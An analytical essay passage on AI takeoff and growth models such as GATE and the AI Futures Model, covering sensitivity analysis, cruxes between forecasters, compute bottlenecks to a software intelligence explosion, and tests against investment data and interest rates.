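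Such an analysis must allow for GATE's occasional failure to find the best investment plan. When a result looks strange, Epoch AI suggests changing the inputs slightly and checking whether the result jumps. Random draws often produce unusual combinations of inputs, where a failed search could be mistaken for a strong effect. Saltelli and colleagues still see some benefit in varying all the inputs together, because doing so nearly always uncovers errors in a model.

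The shape of the time-horizon trend has the largest reported effect in the AI Futures Model. The AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that when Kokotajlo replaced the superexponential trend with an exponential one and kept his other inputs the same, the date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. But the exponential trend gave 2030 with a recent doubling time of about four months, so the shape and the doubling time need to be varied together. METR's Thomas Kwa found that changing the input for the shape could move the date from 2028 to 2049, and thought that no model should depend so heavily on something so poorly defined.

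Kwa's own model has 8 inputs instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. To test it, Kwa fixed one input at a time, drew the others at random, and plotted the median year in which AI automates 99% of AI research. This is close to the first-order index, with medians in place of means, and it avoids Saltelli's objection to holding the other inputs at their central values.

Two inputs had by far the largest effects. One is the exponent for how much harder software research becomes, which corresponds to φ. The other is how much more efficient AI must become to raise the share of research tasks it can do from 50% to 73%. Kwa's range for this increase in efficiency is about 4.5 to 67 times, and the median year stays before 2036 unless the increase exceeds 37 times. The relative importance of labour and compute in research had little effect, because both grow quickly in the model and each contributes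 to progress.

In Davidson's model, GATE and Kwa's model, the date depends heavily on how much automation a given gain in effective compute produces. This finding is useful because it holds under equations that differ in many other ways, but it would be stronger if the models were independent. GATE took its training requirement from Cotra, as Davidson did, and Kwa started from the AI Futures Model. All three models also assume that effective compute determines automation, so it is not surprising that the link between the two matters.

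### From a ranking to a measurement

A ranking of inputs is most useful when researchers use it to decide what to measure. But the input that contributes most to the variance is not always the best one to measure, because better information helps only if it might change a decision. The expected value of information is the average outcome of deciding after learning something, minus the average outcome of deciding now.

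The four waits in the earlier example show the difference. Suppose a government can prepare for AI at a cost of 30, and will lose 100 if it has not prepared and AI arrives within 18 years. AI arrives by then in two of the four equally likely cases, so not preparing costs 50 on average. That is more than the cost of preparing, so the government should prepare.

If the government could learn m first, it would prepare only when m is 1, since AI takes at least 21 years when m is 3. Its average cost would fall from 30 to 15, so learning m is worth 15. Learning D is worth nothing, even though D accounts for about a third of the variance in the wait. The chance of AI within 18 years is one half whether D is 7 or 15, so the government would prepare in either case.

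The answer changes if the loss occurs only when AI arrives within 10 years. The chance of a loss is then one in four, and the government should take the risk, at an average cost of 25. Learning either D or m would now reduce the average cost to 15, so each is worth 10. These figures assume a perfect measurement. A real one is worth less, and its cost must also be subtracted.

Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less stopped measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks are exponentially more expensive to build and test on people. He thought coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if somebody measured it every six months. In August 2026 he and his colleagues added uplift to their forecasts, although their figure for present uplift was still partly a guess. They changed the model because its results were highly sensitive to one input, and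 they did so before they had good measurements.

In February 2026, Kwa suggested ways to measure two of the uncertain inputs. Controlled trials, records of people working with coding agents, and surveys of company staff could show how much research AI automates now. Researchers could measure how quickly automation grows by repeating the uplift studies, giving older AI systems the jobs people now give to newer ones, or counting the tasks AI takes over each year. Kwa listed no measurement for the exponent that corresponds to φ, although it was one of the two inputs with the largest effects.

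METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led forecasters to bring their dates forward in November 2026, is the best example so far of measuring something that the models' sensitivity tests had shown to be important. But METR had been studying AI's effect on programmers since before either model came out, so the tests were at most part of the reason for this measurement.

The Direct Approach is a more modest example. Its results depend heavily on the handicap of human judges, which nobody had measured. Epoch's report describes an experiment that could measure it. Convergence Analysis recommended refining the estimates of this handicap and of the amount of text over which the AI must fool the judge.

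### What the ranking depends on

An input's rank depends on the range the modeller gives it. In the example with four waits, m explained 60% of the variance and D explained 32%. If m can be only 1.5 or 2.5 instead of 1 or 3, its share falls to 31% and D's rises to 65%. The only difference is that the modeller is surer about m. A high rank can therefore mean that an input has a powerful effect or that the modeller knows little about it.

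Overconfidence has the opposite effect, because an input with too narrow a range looks unimportant. The Direct Approach used a formula DeepMind published in 2022 for how a language model's performance improves with size and data. One constant in the formula was 411, with a standard error of 25. Epoch tried to reproduce the result from DeepMind's graph and got 2,085, with a standard error of about 1,300. Epoch calculated that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 data points to get the precision it reported, but probably used about 400.

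When Convergence Analysis put the new constants into a version of Epoch's code, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2054 to 2044. A sensitivity analysis based on the published standard errors would probably have ranked these constants among the least influential inputs.

Modellers may also have a motive to choose narrow ranges. An honest range for every input might give a date anywhere between next year and never, and few clients want to pay for such a vague result. The economist Edward Leamer suspected that some analysts adjust the uncertainty in their inputs until the result looks respectable. Saltelli and colleagues cite him and recommend checking whether the ranges have been made too wide or too narrow before trusting any analysis that affects policy.

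Variance is also a poor measure for a lopsided distribution, as Puy and colleagues acknowledge, and AI forecasts are very lopsided. In December 2025 the AI Futures Model, with Lifland's inputs, gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder but a one-in-ten chance of a date after 2062. Because variance squares each date's distance from the mean, an input that shifts the date from 2070 to 2100 can outrank one that shifts it from 2027 to 2032, though the second matters far more to anyone making plans now. If some runs never reach the milestone, the variance of the date is undefined. Using the median, as Kwa did, avoids this, as does using the probability of reaching the milestone before a given year.

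The standard way of dividing a result's variance among the inputs assumes that the inputs are independent. When they aren't, no unique share of the variance belongs to each input. In Davidson's model they can't be independent, because the distance from 20% to full automation cannot be larger than the distance from today's AI to full automation. Ruling out impossible combinations reduced the median length of takeoff from five years to four, and allowing that AI research may be easier to automate than other work reduced it to three. The AI Futures Model's inputs are also linked, by design. Among its runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doubling times that shrink as fast as in the AI 2027 takeoff model, twice the share among all runs.

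Changing a model's equations can remove its most important input. Kwa's model, for example, does not include the shape of the time-horizon trend, which can shift the AI Futures Model's result by two decades. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about the values of the inputs.

Modellers can deal with part of this by treating the choice of equation as one more input. They write two or more versions, let the computer pick one at random in each run, and calculate an index for the choice. GATE already has switches that could do this, such as the ones Potlogea and Ho used to add doubtful investors and workers who cannot change tasks. The index would cover every version that somebody has written.

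The measured effect would still be zero for anything that all the versions leave out. *GATE* lists several such omissions, including productivity growth unrelated to AI and new kinds of tasks that appear as automation proceeds. Land and natural resources do appear in the equations, but their exponent is zero by default, so doubling the supply of land changes nothing until a user raises the exponent. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch, singled out changes in how people and AI work together as something that could significantly alter its predictions. GATE has no input for these changes, so their measured effect is zero whatever ranges the modeller sets.

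## Locating where people disagree

A crux is a question whose answer would change what a person in a dispute concludes. Two people who disagree about when AI will be able to do every task can't settle the dispute by looking up the date. But if they accept the same equations, they can look for cruxes by each entering their own numbers, then swapping them one at a time to see which ones account for the difference between their dates.

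The earlier formula, W = (R − C) / k, is enough to show this. Suppose one forecaster uses Epoch's defaults (a requirement of 10^36.5 operations and compute growing by half a power of ten a year) and gets a wait of 21.6 years from the start of 2025. Another thinks the requirement is 10^40 and that compute will grow half as fast, and gets 57.2 years. If the first forecaster adopts only the higher requirement, the wait grows by 7 years. Adopting only the slower growth adds 21.6 years. The other 7 years of the gap appear only when both numbers change. The two would do best to discuss compute growth, because it has the larger effect and is measurable.

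Whether a number is a crux also depends on the question. Suppose the two forecasters only want to know whether such AI will arrive before 2050. Adopting either of the second forecaster's numbers moves the first forecaster's date past 2050, to 2053 or 2068, so each number is a crux for the first forecaster. Neither is a crux for the second forecaster, whose date of 2082 moves only to 2068 or 2053 after adopting one of the first forecaster's numbers. The second forecaster would have to be wrong about both numbers for the answer to change.

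### Whether AI will cause explosive growth

Few disputes about AI are as wide as the one about economic growth. According to Potlogea and Ho, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years, while others think world output could grow by more than 30% every year.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which implies that the productivity gain from AI equals the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu estimates that AI will affect roughly 5% of tasks, weighted by their value, and cut their cost by roughly 15%. Those estimates imply a productivity gain of about 0.75% over ten years.

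In GATE, the gain depends on how much the tasks left to people hold back everything else. *GATE* combines the labour on all tasks into a single quantity called effective labour:

T = (∫ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

T_i is the amount of labour on task i, whether human or AI, and the integral adds up all the tasks. In GATE, ρ (rho) is always negative. The more negative it is, the less extra labour on one task can make up for a shortage on another.

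Suppose AI can do a fraction f of the tasks and there is unlimited AI labour to do them. An enormous number raised to a negative power is almost zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the integral. If all L human workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has L / (1 − f) workers. Effective labour is then:

T = [(1 − f) · (L / (1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = L · (1 − f)^((1−ρ)/ρ)

The table shows how many times larger effective labour becomes for three values of ρ. The first is Epoch's default and the last is the most pessimistic value in Epoch's range.

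| Share of tasks AI does (f) | ρ = −0.65 | ρ = −2 | ρ = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 346 | 32 | 16 |

If AI does 5% of the tasks, ρ hardly matters, because few tasks are plentiful enough for the others to hold them back. At 50%, changing ρ from −0.65 to −2 halves the result, and at 90% the same change divides it by eleven. So disagreement about ρ matters only among people who already expect AI to do a large share of the work, not among those who expect it to do as little as Acemoglu does.

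The formula also shows how much automation is needed for explosive growth. For growth to average 30% a year for ten years, output has to reach 13.8 times its starting level. If the stock of buildings and machines keeps pace with effective labour, AI has to do 64% of tasks by the end of the decade when ρ is −0.65, and 83% when ρ is −2. A sceptic who argued for −2 instead of −0.65 would raise the required share considerably, but someone who expects AI to do 90% of tasks would still expect explosive growth.

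The opposite swap works less well, because a sceptic who accepts that AI will do half of all tasks cannot get back to Acemoglu's result by changing ρ alone. Even as ρ goes to minus infinity, effective labour doubles, because twice as many people are available for each remaining task. The sceptic also has to assume that workers cannot change tasks. Effective labour then rises by a factor of only (1 − f)^(1/ρ). With half the tasks automated (f = 0.5), that factor is 2.9 when ρ is −0.65 and 1.15 when ρ is −5. Epoch's example of unlimited labour on a third of all tasks, which multiplies the total by 2.25, also keeps workers on their original tasks. With the same ρ of −0.5, letting them move would multiply it by 3.4.

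The models also differ in what they assume AI labour costs. Even if AI does only 5% of tasks, the formula gives 14% more effective labour at Epoch's default ρ, far more than Acemoglu's gain. The formula treats AI labour on those tasks as free and unlimited, whereas Acemoglu assumes AI makes them 15% cheaper. GATE itself falls between the two, since its AI workers use up compute.

Most of the dispute is therefore about f, which the two sides define differently. In GATE, f depends on which tasks AI can do, while Acemoglu counts the tasks for which companies will find AI worth using within ten years. People could agree about what AI will be able to do in 2035 and still disagree about how much of it businesses will have adopted. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE does not explicitly model how technologies spread through the economy, so it has no parameter that could be changed to reflect the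 sceptics' objection about adoption.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence about adoption, from a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years, but on average the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% in the next three. The answers about the past support Acemoglu's view. If the executives are right about the future, firms will gain more in three years than he expects the economy to gain in ten, though the two measures of productivity may differ.

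ρ has weaker evidence behind it than its place in an economic model suggests. Epoch's default is close to the midpoint of values implied by a study of how easily labour and capital replace each other in the economy as a whole. How easily one task can replace another is a different matter, and the answer might change as AI takes over more tasks.

A common objection to Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* is that it leaves out AI's effect on research. The paper claims to cover the whole economy, but *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that its calculation omits the most important ways AI could raise productivity. For example, productivity growth might double if more fields of research made advances with deep learning. This is a fair criticism of the paper's scope, but it does not explain why growth is so much faster in GATE, which also leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI and holds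 the economy's general level of technology constant. GATE's growth comes from adding AI workers and ordinary capital. Someone who thinks faster science is AI's main benefit disagrees with both models.

### Whether software can accelerate by itself

AI researchers also disagree about whether AI could keep speeding up AI research without more chips, which many people call a software intelligence explosion. In the simplest version of the research equation, if AI does all the research, progress accelerates when r, the returns to research, is above 1, so much of the debate has been about r.

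Tom Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper relies on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI and got central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. According to the paper, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way.

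The main objection is that researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, the researchers might just be waiting for their experiments to run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, represent the objection with the same kind of formula that GATE uses for tasks. Research effort F depends on compute K and labour L, both measured here relative to today:

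F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. If ρ is negative and labour becomes unlimited while compute stays the same, the labour term disappears and F can never exceed γ^(1/ρ). With equal weights, the ceiling is 32 times today's research effort if ρ is −0.2, but 4 times if ρ is −0.5 and 1.4 times if ρ is −2. If ρ is positive, there is no ceiling.

Economists usually describe the same property with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1 / (1 − ρ). It is below 1 when ρ is negative and above 1 when ρ is positive. Whitfill and Wu show that σ determines what a software explosion requires:

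| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for software to keep accelerating on fixed chips |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r is above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | r times the weight on labour is above 1 |
| σ below 1 | Each advance makes the next one easier, so φ is below zero |

In the middle case, with equal weights, r has to be above 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. When σ is below 1, the estimates of r don't matter, because research effort stops growing at its ceiling and progress can then accelerate only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion too. So people who argued about whether r is 0.9 or 1.5 might have done better to argue about σ.

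Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. If companies can easily replace researchers with compute, compute per employee should rise faster than the relative price of labour. Their 27 yearly observations gave a σ of 2.58, which means compute and labour are good substitutes.

They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Each operation has become cheaper, but the largest models have grown so fast that a near-frontier experiment costs more than it used to. With this change, σ came out at −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but with a standard error of 0.18 the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Changing what counts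 as an experiment therefore moves the estimate from one end of the debate to the other.

The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no company figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version holds training compute constant, which under this assumption makes research compute constant too, so the estimate depends only on changes in staff numbers and prices. They warn that it could be badly wrong if the real ratio has changed much over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, that 90% of its research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of released models. The two figures may define research differently. A ratio wrong by a constant factor would not bias σ, but such a large difference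 shows that outsiders know little about the real ratio.

Even so, the exercise led to a better question. According to *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, Epoch, Davidson, and Whitfill and Wu had all framed the compute dispute with this type of formula but chosen different values of ρ. The choice of ρ depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models, which is a more concrete question that an AI company could investigate. Chan and colleagues report that if they do, the limited data available seems to rule out a software explosion. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might learn to do it better.

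A single value of ρ may also be unable to describe research over a very wide range of labour and compute. With ρ at −0.5 and equal weights, a company that had today's researchers but only an abacus for a computer could speed up its research at most fourfold by getting the world's best chips, which is implausibly small. A formula that fits small changes in labour and compute may therefore be useless for predicting what a million AI researchers would achieve, whichever value of ρ people settle on.

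### Research judgement

The AI Futures Project's answer to the compute objection depends on research taste, a skill that its model multiplies by the rate of experimentation. An AI that learns twice as much from each experiment makes as much progress as one that runs twice as many experiments, without needing more chips.

Whitfill and Wu's second version represents this skill as a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. Whitfill and Wu treat this factor as constant, so it has no effect on their conditions for an explosion. If AI kept improving it, the number of useful experiments would keep growing on the same chips, and research effort would not stop at a ceiling. So someone could accept the most pessimistic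 estimate of σ and still expect an explosion if they think AI's judgement will keep improving fast enough.

Evidence about AI's research judgement is limited and mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's, and a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra that found weaknesses in AI's taste and execution. Chan and colleagues report that AI can sometimes predict better than human experts which ideas will work. None of these results measures how fast judgement improves as AI becomes more capable, which is the rate that matters in the AI Futures Model.

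### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid the argument about the right formula by measuring the strength of the whole feedback loop. They multiply three quantities, and software progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

- the returns to research, r
- how much AI research productivity rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient

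They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate r by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research input. Efficiency and input both roughly triple every year, so r is about 1. They set the third quantity at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The product reaches 1 if each point raises research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimate from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers that each point has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

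Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency now makes research about 1.5 times as productive, but it would have to double research productivity for the loop to sustain itself. By this estimate, no explosion was under way in September 2026, though Cunningham and colleagues add that the effect of each point has been growing.

This conclusion also depends on r. If r is 1.2, the lower of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold falls from 15% to about 13% per point, and the present 9% is still too low. If r is 1.9, the threshold is about 8%, and the loop is already strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise r to 2.1. But their figure for growth in research input may also be too low, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold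 in six months. A higher figure would lower r and raise the threshold.

The dispute about an intelligence explosion is thus partly about two growth rates inside AI companies. The companies could settle much of it by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI. They could also test how well labour replaces compute by giving teams random amounts of each. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest a cheaper version with AI labour in place of people. It would cost even less to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Their guesses would be weak evidence, but better informed than the guesses outsiders make now.

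### Whether anyone changed their mind

There is little evidence that naming the cruxes has brought people's conclusions closer. Potlogea and Ho, writing in June 2025 after Epoch had released GATE, described the growth debate as stagnant and saw no sign of convergence. They had changed their own minds about bottlenecks, but they had also helped build GATE. They asked economists to engage with the model so that both sides could find their main disagreements.

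People have changed their views more in the software debate, though mostly about what they think they need to find out. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their own 2025 estimates of σ inconclusive. Davidson, who had argued that compute would probably not prevent an explosion, co-wrote the Chan et al. paper, which calls the evidence on compute mixed. Both papers ask AI companies for nearly the same data. People who expect different outcomes can agree on what data they need, which is more useful than arguing further about the outcome.

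The most careful attempt to resolve a dispute about AI through cruxes did not use a takeoff model. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in 2024. One group was concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the other, mostly superforecasters, was sceptical. Participants spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions.

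The sceptics' median probability of a catastrophe rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from about 25% to 20%. Almost all of the narrowing came from the concerned group, and the two groups were still about twenty percentage points apart.

The institute also measured each crux's usefulness in two ways, by how much one person expects to learn from the answer and by how much two people expect the answer to bring them together. A question can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, for example if the answer would make both sides more worried by the same amount. Participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030. They expected one of the best of these to close only about one percentage point of a twenty-point gap.

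This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that finding a crux will end an argument. But it is weak evidence about whether a shared model would help, because the participants hardly used one. In a write-up of about 150 pages, Davidson, who built a well-known takeoff model, comes up only in two mentions of a podcast appearance. Superforecasters and AI specialists might have disagreed less if they had entered their own numbers into Davidson's model and compared the results. This is a guess, because nobody has tried it with the same people.

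A takeoff model could have helped with only part of their dispute. GATE and Davidson's model calculate how quickly AI becomes capable of doing people's work, but neither has an input for whether such AI would harm anyone. Two people could agree on every number in both models, and one could still put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.12% and the other at 20%.

### Views that a model cannot express

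Swapping numbers works only if both people can express their beliefs in the same model. Two of the reviews Epoch published with GATE show how differently this can turn out.

The economist Ben Golub reviewed GATE favourably for Epoch AI. He wrote that modelling of this kind has to begin somewhere, and that specific equations provide "a starting point to argue about". Because GATE's equations were explicit, he could say exactly where he disagreed. GATE fixes ρ at one value for the whole economy and all time, but Golub expects the relationship between people and AI to change. AI that does routine work at first makes experienced staff more valuable, but it might later supervise or replace them. He suspected that many of GATE's qualitative predictions would not hold if ρ changed over time or differed widely between parts of the economy.

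Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had more trouble locating his disagreement with GATE. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he reported that GATE's scenario for the 95th percentile was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considered most likely. He thought he disagreed with the equations and could not make up for it by changing the inputs, but he was not sure, partly because the website was confusing and one of his simulations never finished. As far as he could tell, GATE effectively left out the possibility that AI would become faster or better at research than any human. GATE also did not cover how much compute goes to experiments, the main subject of the software dispute.

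On the software explosion, at least, Epoch's own account supports Greenblatt. Potlogea and Ho write in a note that software in GATE can improve by several powers of ten in a year only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year. People who expect a software explosion usually think it could happen inside a few companies before the rest of the economy changes much, and no setting in GATE allows for that. If Greenblatt and an economist had compared their inputs in GATE, they might have blamed the returns to research or the training requirement for a disagreement that comes from the model's equations.

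Newer models can represent some views that GATE cannot, but they leave out others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI on AI research: each unit of compute does more research work, and fewer research tasks are left to people. Two people using the model can therefore find that they agree about how fast AI is getting cheaper to run but disagree about how fast it is learning new kinds of work. But the model deliberately leaves out compute for experiments, so it cannot represent the objection that a shortage of chips would stop an intelligence explosion.

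Adding whatever is missing from a model makes cruxes harder to see. Greenblatt could not tell how much many of GATE's components mattered. Golub came away without a short explanation of the main idea that he could give a colleague, and recommended beginning with a much simpler model that demonstrates one result. The formula for effective labour is about the right size. Someone who rejects its answer has to dispute how many tasks AI will do, how cheaply it will do them, how easily workers can move, or how well one task makes up for another. Anyone who accepts all four and still rejects the answer disagrees with the formula itself.

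## Checking assumptions against each other and against observation

People can also use a model on their own, to find out what else their beliefs imply. If a model's assumptions are all true, its result is true, so a false result means that at least one assumption is false, though the mathematics does not show which.

Modellers use this logic in three ways. They can show that an outcome is possible by deriving it from assumptions that most experts accept. They can show that two beliefs conflict, as titotal did by running the AI 2027 model backwards and getting a pace of research that contradicted Jurkovic's own estimate. Or they can work out an observable consequence of a belief, such as higher interest rates, and then look for it.

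### Why GATE's planner spends $25 trillion

Potlogea and Ho use GATE to argue that explosive growth is possible. They started from a standard model of economic growth, added compute and automation, and found large accelerations in most of their simulations. They therefore find it hard to justify a probability below 1% that growth above 30% a year is possible by the end of the century.

This is a good reply to an economist who thinks that standard theory rules out explosive growth. But GATE's result also depends on an assumption that Epoch added to the standard theory, that enough compute will automate every task, including physical ones. An economist can reject that assumption without giving up any standard theory.

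The range of inputs on Epoch's website weakens the argument further. In Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, the economist Seth Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings the site allowed and still got world growth of 10% in 2030. He thought the model should at least allow for a future without a takeoff. If every permitted setting leads to fast growth, getting that result at many settings is not much evidence that fast growth will happen.

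GATE's default results, 23% world growth in 2027 and $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025, raise the question of whether its assumptions are consistent. The investment is so large because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. Suppose that spending $25 trillion now would bring full automation forward from eleven years away to ten, and that the extra year of automation is worth $50 trillion. At a discount rate of 5%, the gain is worth about $31 trillion today, which is more than the cost. If there is only an even chance that full automation is possible, the expected gain falls to about $15 trillion, which is less than the cost.

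Someone who is sure that AI will do all work in about ten years, and also thinks AI companies are spending far too much, needs to explain how both can be true. They could argue that extra spending would not bring full automation forward by a whole year, or that investors would not keep the gains.

Potlogea and Ho concluded that the world may be investing too little in AI, and that the GATE results should move people at least somewhat towards this view. They added that the harm AI development might cause has to be weighed against it. They also acknowledged that GATE may instead be wrong in some way that investors can see. Benzell said that either some of the numbers are silly or people had better prepare for an explosion.

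Benzell and his co-host, Andrey Fradkin, mostly chose the first option. They gave growth above 20% in 2027 a chance of about one in a thousand, and studying the model hardly changed that. Benzell reasoned that even if human-level AI arrived the next day, nobody could build the robots for physical work by 2027. If about a quarter of all work can be done remotely, AI would have to take over essentially all of it at once to push growth above 20%.

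Actual spending was far below *GATE*'s figure, and neither the spending nor its effect on GDP so far looks like the run-up to 23% growth. When Epoch announced *GATE*, it said that investing 10% of world output in compute would be about fifty times the current level, which puts actual investment in early 2025 at about 0.2% of world output, or roughly $200 billion. Even if spending has tripled since then, it is still below 1%. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom.

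A gap this large counts more against the model than against investors. One wrong assumption among GATE's important ones would be enough to explain it, whereas the model can be right only if nearly everyone with money to invest is overlooking an enormous profit. Both could also be partly right. Investors may be judging their own profits correctly while the world as a whole invests too little, because most of the benefits of research go to other people.

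### Taming the model

Epoch built this middle position into GATE as the "R&D wedge", one of the model's three optional obstacles to growth. With a wedge of 10, the value Potlogea and Ho used, the planner divides research spending by ten before calculating its effect. They found that the wedge barely changed the model's investment in 2025.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the wedge applies to research but not to spending on chips and data centres. The wedge is also milder than it looks, because GATE raises research input to the power λ. With Epoch's default λ of 0.14 for software, a planner who sees only a tenth of the input still expects 72% of the rate of progress (0.1^0.14 ≈ 0.72). The test therefore does not show that investment would stay high if developers could keep only a tenth of the benefits.

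The second obstacle is the planner's uncertainty about how far automation can go. The planner considers several curves relating compute to the share of tasks AI can do. The curves are identical at first, but all but one of them level off before full automation. Each time AI passes the point where a curve would have levelled off, the planner rules that curve out and invests with more confidence. Potlogea and Ho gave a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. This uncertainty, more than the wedge, lowered investment to about 15% of world output.

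The third obstacle stops workers from changing tasks, and GATE has no setting between this and perfect mobility.

Growth still became explosive with all three obstacles switched on, but Potlogea and Ho were uneasy about adding more. The more obstacles they added to make the results look reasonable, the more they risked building the answer they wanted into the model. For that reason, they leave the obstacles off by default. Potlogea and Ho also offer other explanations for the gap in investment, including expected regulation, high taxes on AI profits, the unknown cost of automating physical work and investors' reluctance to believe in anything unprecedented. With so many possible explanations, a modeller could easily find a combination that matches actual investment.

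The worry is justified, but a modeller can do more than leave an unrealistic result alone. One option is to set the size of each obstacle from separate evidence, such as studies of how much companies keep of the value their research creates. Another is to adjust the model to match present spending on compute, as *GATE* suggests users might do, and then test it on something else. The spending figure would no longer count as evidence for the model, but the model's results for growth and automation still could.

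### Nordhaus's signs of a singularity

An economic singularity is a point after which growth keeps accelerating without limit. William Nordhaus asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) what people should be able to observe if one is coming.

Whether a singularity is approaching depends on how easily computers and other information technology can replace labour. In the kind of formula that Whitfill and Wu used for research, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to (K/L)^ρ, where K is capital and L is labour. Suppose the two incomes start out equal and capital per worker then grows a thousandfold. Capital's share of income rises from 50% to 80% if ρ is 0.2, which means capital replaces labour easily, but falls to 20% if ρ is −0.2. A rising capital share is therefore one sign of an approaching singularity, and accelerating productivity is another.

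Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. Productivity growth had not accelerated, and capital's share of income had risen only slowly. He concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate ChatGPT, so the tests are now more useful as a baseline for newer data than as an assessment of current AI.

The signs also depend on the model. Nordhaus tested one set of assumptions out of many, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, and GATE's assumptions lead to different signs. Suppose AI does half of all tasks and supplies a hundred times as much labour on each as people supply on each of the rest. At Epoch's default setting for bottlenecks, effective labour is then 5.4 times what it was without AI. But AI earns only about 5% of the income from labour, because its labour is so plentiful that it is cheap. So someone who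 believes GATE's equations could see capital's share of income hardly move and still expect explosive growth.

### Interest rates

GATE can't be tested against wages or interest rates, because a planner makes all the decisions in the model and nothing has a price. Epoch wants to change this. Prices depend on what people expect, so a model that produced them could be checked against actual prices long before AI had automated much of the economy.

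Chow and colleagues made an argument of this kind without a takeoff model. People value an extra $100 less when they are rich. Anyone who expects AI to make them much richer has little reason to save and a good reason to borrow, so borrowers have to offer lenders more. Anyone who expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to save either. Expecting either outcome should therefore raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In the simplest case:

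i = d + g / e

Here i is the real interest rate, d is how much people discount the future, including for the risk of dying, g is the growth rate of consumption, and e measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If d is 1% and e is 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% a year gives 31%.

Few investors are certain of a takeoff, so the table applies the same reasoning to a ten-year loan when a takeoff is only possible. Growth stays at 1% for seven years, then either continues at 1% or jumps to 30% for the last three.

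| Chance of the jump | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 25% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| Certain | 10.7% |

A 10% chance adds only 0.6 percentage points, because the money matters most to lenders in the futures where they have not become rich.

In a blog post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong about it. Someone who expected it soon could not also believe that markets were good at predicting it.

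Their evidence that expected growth raises real rates comes from inflation-linked bonds and from surveys of forecasters in 89 countries. All of it concerns ordinary growth of a few per cent a year, so applying it to 30% growth is a long extrapolation.

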